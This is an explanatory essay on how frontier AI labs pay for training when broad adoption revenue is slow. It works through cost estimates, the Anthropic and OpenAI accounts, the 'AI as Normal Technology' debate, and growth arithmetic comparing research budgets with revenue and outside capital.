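# Financing Frontier AI Training Without Broad Adoption Revenue

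## What does frontier AI cost, and where can the money come from?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general AI models of their time. A small number of organisations, usually called AI labs, train them. Some labs are independent (OpenAI, Anthropic) and others sit inside larger companies (Google DeepMind, Meta). Training takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips running for months in data centres. For most of their short history, the independent labs have spent far more than their customers paid them, and investors have made up the difference.

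How long investors will have to keep doing so depends partly on diffusion, the spread of a technology into regular use by people and organisations. Slow diffusion would delay broad adoption revenue, the income from AI use across most sectors and firms rather than from a few heavy users. Some people infer that capability growth (improvement in the best models, whether or not anyone uses them) would then slow too, because there would be too little money to pay for it. Testing that inference requires knowing what the money buys and who has to provide it, and the published figures are easy to misread on both points.

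### What an AI lab spends money on

The most visible cost is the final training run, which produces the model a lab releases. Before that, the lab pays for research experiments, which include trial runs at various scales, producing synthetic training data, and training models it never releases. The third cost is inference, which means running a finished model to answer users or do tasks. Inference costs grow with use, while a training run costs the same however many people use the model. The fourth cost is staff.

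Developers no longer publish what their largest training runs cost, so outsiders estimate it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, start from the number of arithmetic operations in a run (floating-point operations, or FLOP) and convert it into dollars:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP in the run}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

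Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a real run achieves. Denain and Wu, in an analysis published by the research institute Epoch AI, assume 15% to 35% for the main phase of training. A run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is within the range Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's GPT-4o. If each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and utilisation is 25%, it performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per hour. The run then needs roughly 34 million chip-hours and costs about $67 million at $2 per chip-hour.

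OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, was a bigger project. Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware than about the number of operations, so it worked from the hardware: 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million and multiplying the high ends gives $1.2 billion, though the true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme.

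These sums look modest beside the usual headlines about AI spending, and the reason is that the final run is a small part of development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, plus $1.8 billion on inference. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went on the final runs of released models. The underlying numbers come from documents that investors received in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection, and Epoch AI had to guess over how many years OpenAI was writing off its research compute. The proportion seems sturdier than the amounts. Denain and Wu found final runs in the minority at two much smaller Chinese companies as well, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares: the share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. (All three estimates have wide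 error bars.)

A lab's final training run can shrink while its total compute spending grows. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, by Epoch AI's estimate, but probably more compute in total once experiments are included, since OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. For 2026, OpenAI has committed to roughly $50 billion of compute for all purposes, which Epoch AI puts at about three times the 2025 total. Whether a lab can afford frontier training therefore depends on the cost of its whole research programme, and the price of a single run is a poor guide to that cost.

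The best recent figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it had to file before selling shares to the public, dated October 26. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* attributes at least $5.93 billion of the rest to training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models, and at most $640 million to free access for the public. Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool and does not disclose how it allocates the cost among these uses, so outsiders still cannot tell how much one Claude training run costs.

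Each employee is expensive, but staff as a whole cost much less than compute. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reported that the company's operating expenses for the first nine months of the year were $34.5 billion, including $18.8 billion for compute and infrastructure. The remaining $15.7 billion covers wages, billions in fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude, and a large donation programme.

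### Renting chips and owning them

Labs rent most of their compute. OpenAI owned no significant amount in 2024. Anthropic's compute bill consists of cloud fees, data-centre rent, equipment leases and energy, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. These are running costs for the lab. The companies that rent out the compute, by contrast, bought the chips and put up the buildings before any customer paid. Spending on such long-lived assets is capital expenditure, or capex, and accountants spread it over the asset's life as depreciation.

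Adding a cloud company's capex to an AI lab's compute expense counts the same chips twice. Suppose a cloud company pays $100 million for chips that last five years and rents them to a lab for $30 million a year. In the first year, the cloud company reports $100 million of capex and the lab reports $30 million of compute expense. The sum is $130 million, but only $100 million has gone into chips, and the lab's rent goes towards those same chips, as well as the cloud company's electricity and profit. Over five years the lab pays $150 million, so the combined total reaches $250 million for one $100 million set of chips. The rent is the right measure of what the lab has to raise this year. Capex is the better measure of what the whole industry has to raise for equipment, and it falls due years before most of the rent comes in.

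The biggest providers of rented computing are the hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle that build and rent out computing at very large scale. Meta is usually counted among them, though it builds mainly for itself. The four largest planned $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to a tally of their plans after first-quarter results in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. By July, analysts expected around $730 billion for 2026 from those four and Oracle combined, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026). The two totals come from different methods, so the difference between them is not Oracle's share.

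Both totals cover more than frontier AI. They include warehouses, ordinary cloud servers and anything else the companies build, because the companies do not consistently report AI spending separately. Even most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI, which puts AI capex at close to $1 trillion a year. OpenAI's $50 billion compute bill for 2026 equals about 7% of the four companies' planned capex. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's bill is largely rent while capex is a purchase price, but it suggests that a frontier lab is a large customer that accounts for only a small part of the building programme.

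### The accounts of one small company

News reports describe the finances of AI labs with half a dozen different measures, and an invented lab, Larkfield, can show how they differ. Larkfield earns $100 million from customers over the year. Sales grow all year, and $15 million of that revenue comes in December. Some customers also pay $20 million in advance for next year's service, which counts as cash now but as revenue later. Larkfield's costs come to $140 million: $10 million for a final training run, $60 million for experiments, $30 million for inference and $40 million for staff. It pays $10 million of the staff costs in shares, which uses no cash. It also pays $5 million in interest.

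Larkfield once borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender may swap for shares. Investors now value the company more highly, so the notes are worth $200 million more, and Larkfield must record that increase as a loss. On the last day of the year, it also buys $25 million of servers of its own.

| Measure | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | what customers' use over the year was worth | $100m |
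| Run rate | December's $15m × 12 | $180m |
| Operating loss | $100m − $140m | −$40m |
| Net loss | −$40m, less $5m interest and $200m on the notes | −$245m |
| Operating cash flow | $120m in from customers, $130m out in costs, $5m out in interest | −$15m |
| Free cash flow | −$15m, less $25m of servers | −$40m |

The run rate assumes that a full year will look like the latest month or quarter, which makes it a forecast of sorts, and for a fast-growing company it runs far ahead of revenue actually earned. The net loss looks catastrophic, yet most of it is the rise in Larkfield's own value. What somebody else must supply in cash is the $40 million at the bottom. (That it matches the operating loss is a coincidence of the numbers.)

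The figures in real accounts differ just as widely. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, gives a run rate of about $46 billion, while its revenue over the twelve months to June 2026 was a little under $20 billion. From January to September it had revenue of $33.2 billion, an operating loss of $1.3 billion and a net loss of $104 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. Of the net loss, $94.3 billion was a non-cash charge, mostly for the same reason as Larkfield's. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over those nine months, according to Sacra, a company that compiles data on private firms.

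OpenAI looks worse than Anthropic on the measures available for it. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which became public through the press rather than a regulator. They showed revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion. OpenAI's operating loss of $20.92 billion is the figure comparable to Anthropic's $1.3 billion, though the periods differ.

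The last step, from operating to free cash flow, subtracts capital expenditure, so it matters much more to a company that builds data centers than to a lab that rents computing capacity. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $3.9 billion of operating cash flow and $482 million of capex, leaving $3.4 billion of free cash flow, according to figures in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*. Amazon reported $148.5 billion of operating cash flow over the twelve months to March, but only $1.2 billion of free cash flow. Some of Amazon's spending pays for machines that Anthropic rents, so a lab's healthy cash flow can depend on heavy spending by another company. Assessing whether AI pays for itself requires looking at both companies' finances.

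### Where the money can come from

Whatever the company, one line of bookkeeping has to balance:

$$\text{spending on better models} = \text{cash left over from customers} + \text{outside capital}$$

Larkfield spent $70 million on training and experiments, $20 million on researchers' cash pay, and $25 million on servers, for a total of $115 million. Its customers paid $120 million, and $45 million of that went to inference, other staff and interest. The remaining $75 million went toward the $115 million, and outside capital, meaning money from lenders, shareholders or governments, covered the other $40 million.

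An identity like this is true by definition, so it can't be used to make predictions, but it does show that a shortfall in one term requires a change in another. If customers bring in less than expected, either outside capital rises or spending on models falls.

A lab doesn't have to spend outside capital in the year it raises it. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to a passage of its filing quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is a large reserve against a bad year, but Anthropic has also signed purchase and lease commitments of about $895 billion, almost all for compute, with roughly half due by the end of 2030.

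"Cash left over" is also hard to define, because part of a lab's research spending is closer to upkeep than to investment. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026, but models less than six months old brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. A lab that stopped developing new models would probably see its income fade within a year or so. When OnlyCFO counted half of Anthropic's R&D as a cost of serving customers, a share it admits is arbitrary, the 85 cents fell to about 55.

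Money for frontier AI can come from six kinds of payer. The first is customers, who may be many firms each spending a little or a few spending heavily; both count the same way in the identity. A lab inside a big technology company can also use that company's profits from advertising, shopping or ordinary cloud services. Lenders can advance money against future income, sometimes through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company set up to own the chips and borrow against them. Chip makers and cloud companies can invest in a lab that then buys from them, which critics call a circular deal. Private or public shareholders can invest in exchange for a claim on profits that may be many years away. Governments can pay from taxes or through sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds.

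## Why might slow adoption cut off funding for better AI?

The best-known case for slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University published in April 2025. They argue that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades. Their forecast is about the use of AI, so drawing conclusions from it about AI labs' finances requires a further argument.

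### Four stages between research and economic change

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slide talk for a World Bank conference, divides the path from research to economic change into four stages, each with its own speed limits.

| Stage | Example | Where progress shows up | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | large language models, the models behind chatbots | benchmarks | researchers crowd around popular ideas |
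| Products | an AI code editor | trials of people with and without the tool | models can do a task but not reliably |
| Early adoption | individuals making simple apps with AI | surveys | learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | extreme personalisation | economic indicators | organisations, laws and norms have to change |

The first limit applies before anyone has a product to sell. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project (a forecasting group that expects much faster change), quotes a passage in which Narayanan and Kapoor note that the number of machine-learning papers doubles in under two years. They doubt that progress keeps pace, citing an analysis of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

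*Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts analysis that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, repeats their bar exam example to illustrate the step from model to product. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers. But lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions, so the score gave a law firm little idea of what the model could do for it.

Early adopters then have to find out whether a product works for them. The hospital software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. Adaptation can take the longest because it often requires many people to change at once. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious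 drawbacks.

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan restated the thesis in much the same terms. Before a new capability can affect the economy, they argue, companies have to build products, change how their staff work and deal with regulation.

### Missing feedback and missing money

Slow adoption could hold back the models themselves in two different ways. One, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, is by limiting the feedback from real use that AI needs.

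Self-driving cars are their standard example. A company tests its cars on real roads, records the situations they handle badly, trains the next version on those records, and sends the cars into harder conditions. Because mistakes are dangerous, each round can only be somewhat larger than the one before, and the process has taken over two decades. By contrast, AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, needed about three hours of games against itself to become better at chess than any human. Losing harmed no one, and the program could play as fast as its chips allowed.

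Narayanan thinks most valuable work is more like driving than chess. He thinks models have already learned what they can from the internet and now have to learn by doing. Second Thoughts adds some of the essay's reasons: companies guard trade secrets, and much of what their staff know has never been written down. Scientific knowledge may also require experiments on people, from drug trials to economic policy, and no society will allow these to scale up as fast as software does.

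Critics dispute this claim about machine learning. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, debated it with Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* in April 2025. Cotra suggested that practice in games and simulations might transfer to real tasks. After ten million practice runs on video games, a model might need only ten thousand real examples to learn a lawyer's job, instead of ten million. Narayanan agreed that transfer on that scale would count against his view. AI Futures Project makes a similar point about driving, which teenagers learn in a few months of irregular practice. The two decades may therefore reflect how inefficiently present systems learn, and later ones could learn more efficiently.

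If few people pay for AI, labs may be unable to afford the compute for better models, however good their data is.

Feedback and money often come from different users. Someone who uses a free chatbot supplies conversations but pays nothing, and AI Futures estimates that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day. A defence ministry that runs a model on its own secure network may pay a lot but send back no data. So evidence that models can learn in simulation doesn't show that labs can fund their training, and a profitable lab could still lack the experience its models need. The funding argument is only about money, so testing it fairly means assuming that labs can get all the data they want and asking whether they can still pay for the compute.

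### What Narayanan and Kapoor claim about money

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their own essay, partly because readers kept misunderstanding it. Interest in the essay had surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. They found the surge strange, because they predict slow timelines "not because capabilities will hit a wall" but because AI's effects on the world will be gradual even if models keep improving fast. They wrote that neither a poor model launch nor a breakthrough should change whether people agree with them.

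That position is in tension with the funding argument, because if capabilities can advance rapidly while adoption stays slow, somebody must be paying for the advance. The guide contains no claim about who is paying, or about capital at all.

The AI as Normal Technology guide argues that labs are moving their effort from models to products. It gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI concentrated on making easy to use. OpenAI also sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on uses such as personalised advice about pesticides. The guide's explanation is that labs are reluctantly accepting that a very capable model might not overcome the barriers to adoption by itself, so they have to work on getting people to use it. A reader could infer from the shift that labs are short of cash, but the guide does not give that as the reason.

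In the debate between Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra came closer to making a claim about capital. She worried that labs would aim most of their effort at speeding up AI research while trying to "make enough money to keep going". She thought they were doing just enough on products to keep investors excited for the next funding round. Narayanan answered that labs had been forced into much more product work than they had hoped, but he did not say what had forced them. The reason he gave for expecting labs to deploy their models was that much of the learning has to happen during deployment, which is the feedback argument. If anything, Cotra's remark counts against the funding argument, because it describes labs that get by on modest revenue and enthusiastic investors.

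In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wrote a forecast of the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but his predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he conceded in a podcast discussion with one of them. So the technology could advance as predicted for several years without the expected social changes. But during those years, investors were covering most of the independent labs' costs, which were much smaller than they are now.

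Neither Narayanan nor Kapoor argues in the guide, the slides or the Cotra debate that slow adoption will cut off the labs' funding. This claim is an inference from their thesis, and the numbered version below is a reconstruction that should not be attributed to them.

### The argument in five premises

1. Training budgets must keep growing if the best models are to keep improving at their recent pace.
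2. Revenue must eventually pay for those budgets.
3. Enough revenue will come only from broad adoption.
4. Broad adoption is slow.
5. Outside capital will not fill the gap for long.

If all five hold, labs will have to stop expanding their training budgets, which here cover the whole research programme, before broad adoption arrives. Capability growth will then slow, though a lab that can't afford a bigger budget next year can still do research with a budget the size of this year's.

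**Budgets must keep growing.** This assumption fits the recent past, when OpenAI's research compute bill rose between 2024 and 2025. Whether budgets have to keep growing depends on how much of the improvement in models comes from spending. Narayanan told Cotra he had seen nothing to suggest that more compute, without new ideas, could make AI agents reliable. If he is right, extra money buys less progress than the size of the budgets suggests, and losing it would do less damage. AI Futures expects better algorithms, some of them found by AI, to account for more of the progress, which would also make growing budgets less necessary. Useful evidence would include how quickly the compute needed for a given level of capability falls, and how research would fare on a frozen budget.

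Almost everyone would accept that an independent AI company must eventually cover its spending from revenue, but "eventually" could mean next year or 2040, depending on who funds the company and when its payments fall due. A lender has fixed dates for repayment. A shareholder can wait much longer, or sell to somebody more patient. A lab inside a profitable technology company can draw on advertising revenue until the parent's shareholders object, and a government may not want its money back at all. Roughly half of Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments fall due by the end of 2030, so its timeline is already fairly specific.

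**Enough revenue needs broad adoption.** This looks like the weakest premise, because it conflates diffusion with revenue. Diffusion in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense depends on how many people use AI, for how long and for what, while a lab's revenue depends on how much those users pay in total. A lab would earn $100 billion a year from a hundred million workers paying $1,000 each or from one million paying $100,000 each.

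Customers also start paying for the technology when they start using it, whereas most of the economic change in the four-stage scheme comes at the end, when organisations reorganise around it. Narayanan compares AI to the electrification of factories, which took a long time to pay off because owners had to redesign the factory floor. But an owner who installed electric motors and changed nothing else still had to pay the electricity company every month. Similarly, a firm can buy AI subscriptions for all its staff years before it works out what to do with them, although it may cancel if it never does. The relevant evidence is the labs' revenue by customer and industry, and whether those customers renew.

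**Broad adoption is slow.** The normal-technology thesis directly supports this part of the funding argument. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which is making a product available, even to hundreds of millions of people, from diffusion, which is people using it seriously. They note that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

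Slow adoption could cut off funding only if it is slow compared with the growth of training budgets. A technology can be decades from transforming the economy and still triple its revenue every year if it starts from a small base. Second Thoughts also raises the possibility that a few bold adopters, such as start-ups or countries with little regulation, will outcompete cautious ones and force them to follow.

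People also disagree about whether better models would speed up adoption. If they do, research spending partly creates the revenue that pays for it. Narayanan and Kapoor think capability improvements won't overcome the barriers to adoption. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from its newest models, but this is only partial evidence that better models speed up adoption, because existing customers may have switched to them. It would count against Narayanan and Kapoor only if the new models brought in work that customers had previously refused to give to AI.

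The premise that outside capital won't last requires that capital to run out before revenue catches up, which is more plausible if AI spreads slowly and less plausible if the reserve is large. It also depends heavily on what investors believe. In introducing Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, O'Reilly described the idea that artificial general intelligence is just around the corner as a map that has shaped technology investment, and asked what happens if the map is wrong. Investors who accept that idea can tolerate weak sales in 2027 because they expect a much larger payoff, while those who expect AI to be a normal technology will treat the same sales as a forecast of future revenue.

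The premises are therefore less independent than they appear in the list. Disappointing revenue leaves a lab needing more outside money, and may also frighten the funders it was counting on. The funding argument is strongest when this happens, because both sources of money shrink together. But some companies, such as Anthropic, have very large cash reserves, and some funders don't depend on AI revenue at all. Testing the premise requires examining each possible funder.

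### The most aggressive adopters

AI Futures disputes the fourth premise. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor draw their examples of slow adoption from the most conservative users, such as hospitals and courts, but that the most aggressive users will set the pace.

Part of the case for fast adoption is that general-purpose chatbots changed how adoption works. In the 2010s, a hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, pay the developer millions of dollars, hire specialists to install the software and train its doctors. Now a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT and ask whether anything looks wrong, without any decision by the hospital. The two camps disagree about current adoption almost as much as about future adoption. AI Futures cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association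 survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up one percentage point from the year before.

AI Futures makes a good argument about use but a much weaker one about revenue. The developer received its millions by going through the hospital's management, which was slow. A doctor who bypasses management may use a free account or a cheap monthly subscription. Replacing one hospital contract would take a great many such doctors, though the total number of doctors is also large.

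The other part of the case is that some adopters matter more than others. In her debate with Narayanan, Cotra said that he was asking when AI would reach every job, which the most cautious professions will delay, while she was asking where the first explosive consequences would appear. AI Futures considers three groups of adopters most important: the labs themselves, the government (especially politicians and their staff), and the military. Labs face little regulation, know their own models well and already use them. If AI makes AI research much faster, capabilities could advance rapidly while most of the economy has barely begun to adapt.

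Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2026 that their argument about AI's economic effects doesn't apply to misuse, because someone who wants to misuse AI doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. A lab using its own model can also skip much of that process.

But a training budget depends on the total that all adopters pay, not on the first or last to adopt, and AI Futures doesn't add up that total in its discussion of diffusion. A lab earns nothing from using its own model. It has to buy compute for its researchers' AI assistants as well as for training, so heavy internal use raises its costs until it produces something that outsiders will buy. (Internal use could also make research cheaper, which would help with the first premise.) A model can also influence government while bringing in almost no revenue. AI Futures mentions press reports in 2025 that American officials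 might have used a chatbot to work out tariff rates, which the government denied. If they did, a single chat session shaped US trade policy, and the company behind the chatbot earned next to nothing from it.

The US Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025, according to AI Futures. That total is less than a tenth of what Epoch AI expected OpenAI alone to spend on research compute that year. Military contracts could grow, but at the time they were far from covering the cost of research compute.

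AI Futures notes that the amount users are willing to spend on AI has been growing at a historically fast rate. It presents this growth as a sign of how much AI matters to its users, and leaves open whether the growth is fast enough to keep up with the cost of training.

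## How quickly would the bill outgrow the revenue?

Revenue can grow historically fast and still fall behind if costs grow faster. Outsiders have reasonable estimates of how fast costs grow, so the comparison can start with costs.

### The growth of the bill

A developer that wants five times as much compute next year doesn't have to pay five times as much, because a dollar buys more computing every year. The bill grows by

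$$\text{yearly cost growth} = \frac{\text{yearly growth in compute}}{\text{yearly growth in computing per dollar}}$$

where each rate is a multiple, so 2 means doubling. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard dated November 5, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020. Chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. Five divided by 1.49 is about 3.4, close to the dashboard's own figure of 3.5 for training costs. (The two inputs cover different periods, so an exact match would be luck.) Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 for the growth of compute, which puts cost growth anywhere between 2.7 and 4.

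Across the industry, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Dividing by 1.49 again implies that spending grows by a factor of about 1.7 a year. This is consistent with hyperscalers' capex, which has been growing by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Two years ago the best estimate of cost growth was lower. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. They counted energy, staff and amortised hardware cost, which includes only the run's share of the hardware's working life. Over four years, growth of 2.4 times a year multiplies a bill by 33,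 while growth of 3.5 times a year multiplies it by 150.

The purchase price of the hardware in a training cluster has risen more slowly, at 1.9 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. One reason is that training runs have become longer, which Epoch AI estimates accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. A run that lasts twice as long uses twice as many chip-hours on the same chips. Developers can't keep lengthening runs indefinitely, because a rival who starts later on better chips may finish with a better model. Once runs stop getting longer, which Epoch AI thinks could happen around 2027, either compute will grow more slowly or developers will have to enlarge their clusters faster.

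There is less evidence on the growth of whole research programmes, which are what labs have to fund. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, but those totals include inference for customers, which grows partly because revenue grows. OpenAI's spending on research compute alone grew by a factor of only about 1.8 between 2024 and 2025. A frontier research budget could therefore plausibly grow by a factor of 1.8 to 3.5 a year.

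### A worked case

Take a lab that spent $10 billion on research and training last year and multiplies that budget by 2.5 every year. Its revenue is stuck at $50 billion a year, because hardly any new customers arrive. After the cost of serving the customers it has, 40% of the revenue is left, or $20 billion. (Anthropic kept far more than 40% in early 2026, so the case is harsh on that point.)

| Year | Research and training budget | Cash left from customers | Outside capital needed | Running total of outside capital |
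|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25bn | $20bn | $5bn | $5bn |
| 2 | $62.5bn | $20bn | $42.5bn | $47.5bn |
| 3 | $156bn | $20bn | $136bn | $184bn |
| 4 | $391bn | $20bn | $371bn | $554bn |
| 5 | $977bn | $20bn | $957bn | $1,511bn |

Over the first four years the lab spends about $634 billion, its customers supply $80 billion, and outside capital has to find the other $554 billion. In general, if the budget starts at $C_0$ and grows $g$ times a year, and a share $m$ of a constant revenue $R$ is left over, the outside capital needed over $n$ years is

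$$C_0\,\frac{g\,(g^n-1)}{g-1} - n\,m\,R$$

The gap widens slowly at first, then very fast. Less than a tenth of the four-year shortfall comes in the first two years, and two thirds comes in the fourth. Investors could therefore watch this lab for two years, see a shortfall that any large fund could cover, and conclude that the funding argument was wrong. The fifth year's budget is larger than the previous four years' budgets combined.

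The result depends heavily on the growth rates. The table below repeats the calculation with a budget that grows by a factor of 1.9 each year, the rate for cluster hardware, and with revenue that starts at the same $50 billion and doubles every year because better models attract more spending. In the last two rows, the lab saves any early surplus and spends it later.

| Budget growth | Revenue growth | Four-year budget | Cash left from customers | Outside capital over four years | Gap in year 5 |
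|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | none | $634bn | $80bn | $554bn | $957bn |
| 1.9× | none | $254bn | $80bn | $174bn | $228bn |
| 2.5× | 2× | $634bn | $600bn | $34bn | $337bn |
| 1.9× | 2× | $254bn | $600bn | none | none |

With doubling revenue and the faster budget, the lab pays its own way for three years. It then needs $71 billion in the fourth year and $337 billion in the fifth. What decides the long run is which of the two multiples is larger. If revenue grows $r$ times a year and $r$ is smaller than $g$, the time until customers no longer cover the budget is

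$$t = \frac{\ln(mR_0/C_0)}{\ln(g/r)}$$

where $R_0$ is revenue at the start. With revenue doubling, that is about three years.

Doubling starting revenue from $50 billion to $100 billion would postpone the gap by only nine months if revenue then stayed flat. The higher figure is close to the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had reached about $105 billion by August 2026. Revenue growth would help the lab far more than a higher starting level.

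The doubling in the table is also slow by recent standards. You and Bye (2026) found in *An update on AI's most important number* that the two labs' combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. If revenue outgrew the budget indefinitely, the lab would never need outside capital again, but that can't go on for long either. Revenue that starts at $50 billion and grows fivefold a year reaches $31 trillion in the fourth year, nearly a third of current world output. You and Bye make the same point with the actual figures. If the two labs' revenue tripled every year, it would match the current world economy in about six years. They call this a naive calculation and don't offer it as a forecast, but it shows that within six years, either the growth slows or AI has reshaped the economy.

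### How much time outside capital buys

If the lab with flat revenue raised ten times as much outside capital, about $5.5 trillion instead of $554 billion, the money would cover the fifth and sixth years and run out during the seventh. Because each year costs 2.5 times as much as the last, even a very large increase in capital adds only a few years. Any fixed sum eventually runs out unless revenue starts growing at a rate comparable to costs.

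Outside capital also costs money. Lenders charged 8.5% on the riskiest part of a 2026 deal to finance chips for Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). At that rate, interest on $554 billion of debt would be $47 billion a year, more than twice the cash left over from the lab's customer revenue. Selling shares would avoid the interest, but shareholders would expect a larger eventual return.

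A delay of a few years can still be decisive if something changes in the meantime. Capital does arrive well before revenue. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its run rate was under $9 billion, and investors have since lent nearly $50 billion for it. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth, which fits the table above, where the early gaps are easy to fill.

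Labs could grow somewhat even if no one built more data centres, because most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other users. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. If two labs held 20% between them and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's total. To sustain fourfold growth, capex would have to more than double every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

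A lab that reached the limit and froze its budget could still buy about 1.5 times as much computing each year as the year before if chips keep improving at the present pace.

### Forecasts built on this arithmetic

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the optimistic forecast in June 2024, in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected the largest training cluster to cost tens of billions of dollars in 2026, hundreds of billions in 2028 and over $1 trillion by 2030. He described the numbers as very rough, and his assumptions that compute would grow tenfold every two years and computing per dollar would improve 35% a year imply closer to half a trillion dollars for 2030. He put total AI investment at about $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030.

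OpenAI's revenue run rate had doubled in the six months to February 2024, and Aschenbrenner projected from that pace that a big technology company would reach a $100 billion run rate from AI around the middle of 2026. He pointed out that Microsoft Office has about 350 million paying subscribers; if a third of them bought a $100-a-month AI add-on, it would bring in $140 billion a year. He expected investment to stay ahead of revenue, since turning an order for chips into a product takes years, but he thought companies would keep placing orders ten times larger as long as the last order had paid off.

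Aschenbrenner's spending forecast has held up well and was, if anything, too low. Epoch AI put total AI capex at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, about double his figure. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, compared with the roughly one million he predicted. His revenue milestone slipped slightly. OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion in August 2026, but only together, and neither is the kind of established giant he had in mind. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of *How did Leo do?*, which graded the essay two years on, thought he had done "pretty darn well", and readers most disputed its verdict on open-source models. This record is so far a weak test of the funding argument, because revenue has not yet been slow and the steps to $2 trillion and $8 trillion are still to come.

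In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) applied the same arithmetic and expected a slowdown. He compared the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the one OpenAI planned for Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Raw computing power rises about 160-fold over those four years, or 3.55 times a year, while computing per dollar improves about 1.4 times a year. The cost of a frontier training system rises from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026, or 2.35 times a year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov called borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought probably couldn't happen unless AI had crossed important capability thresholds by then.

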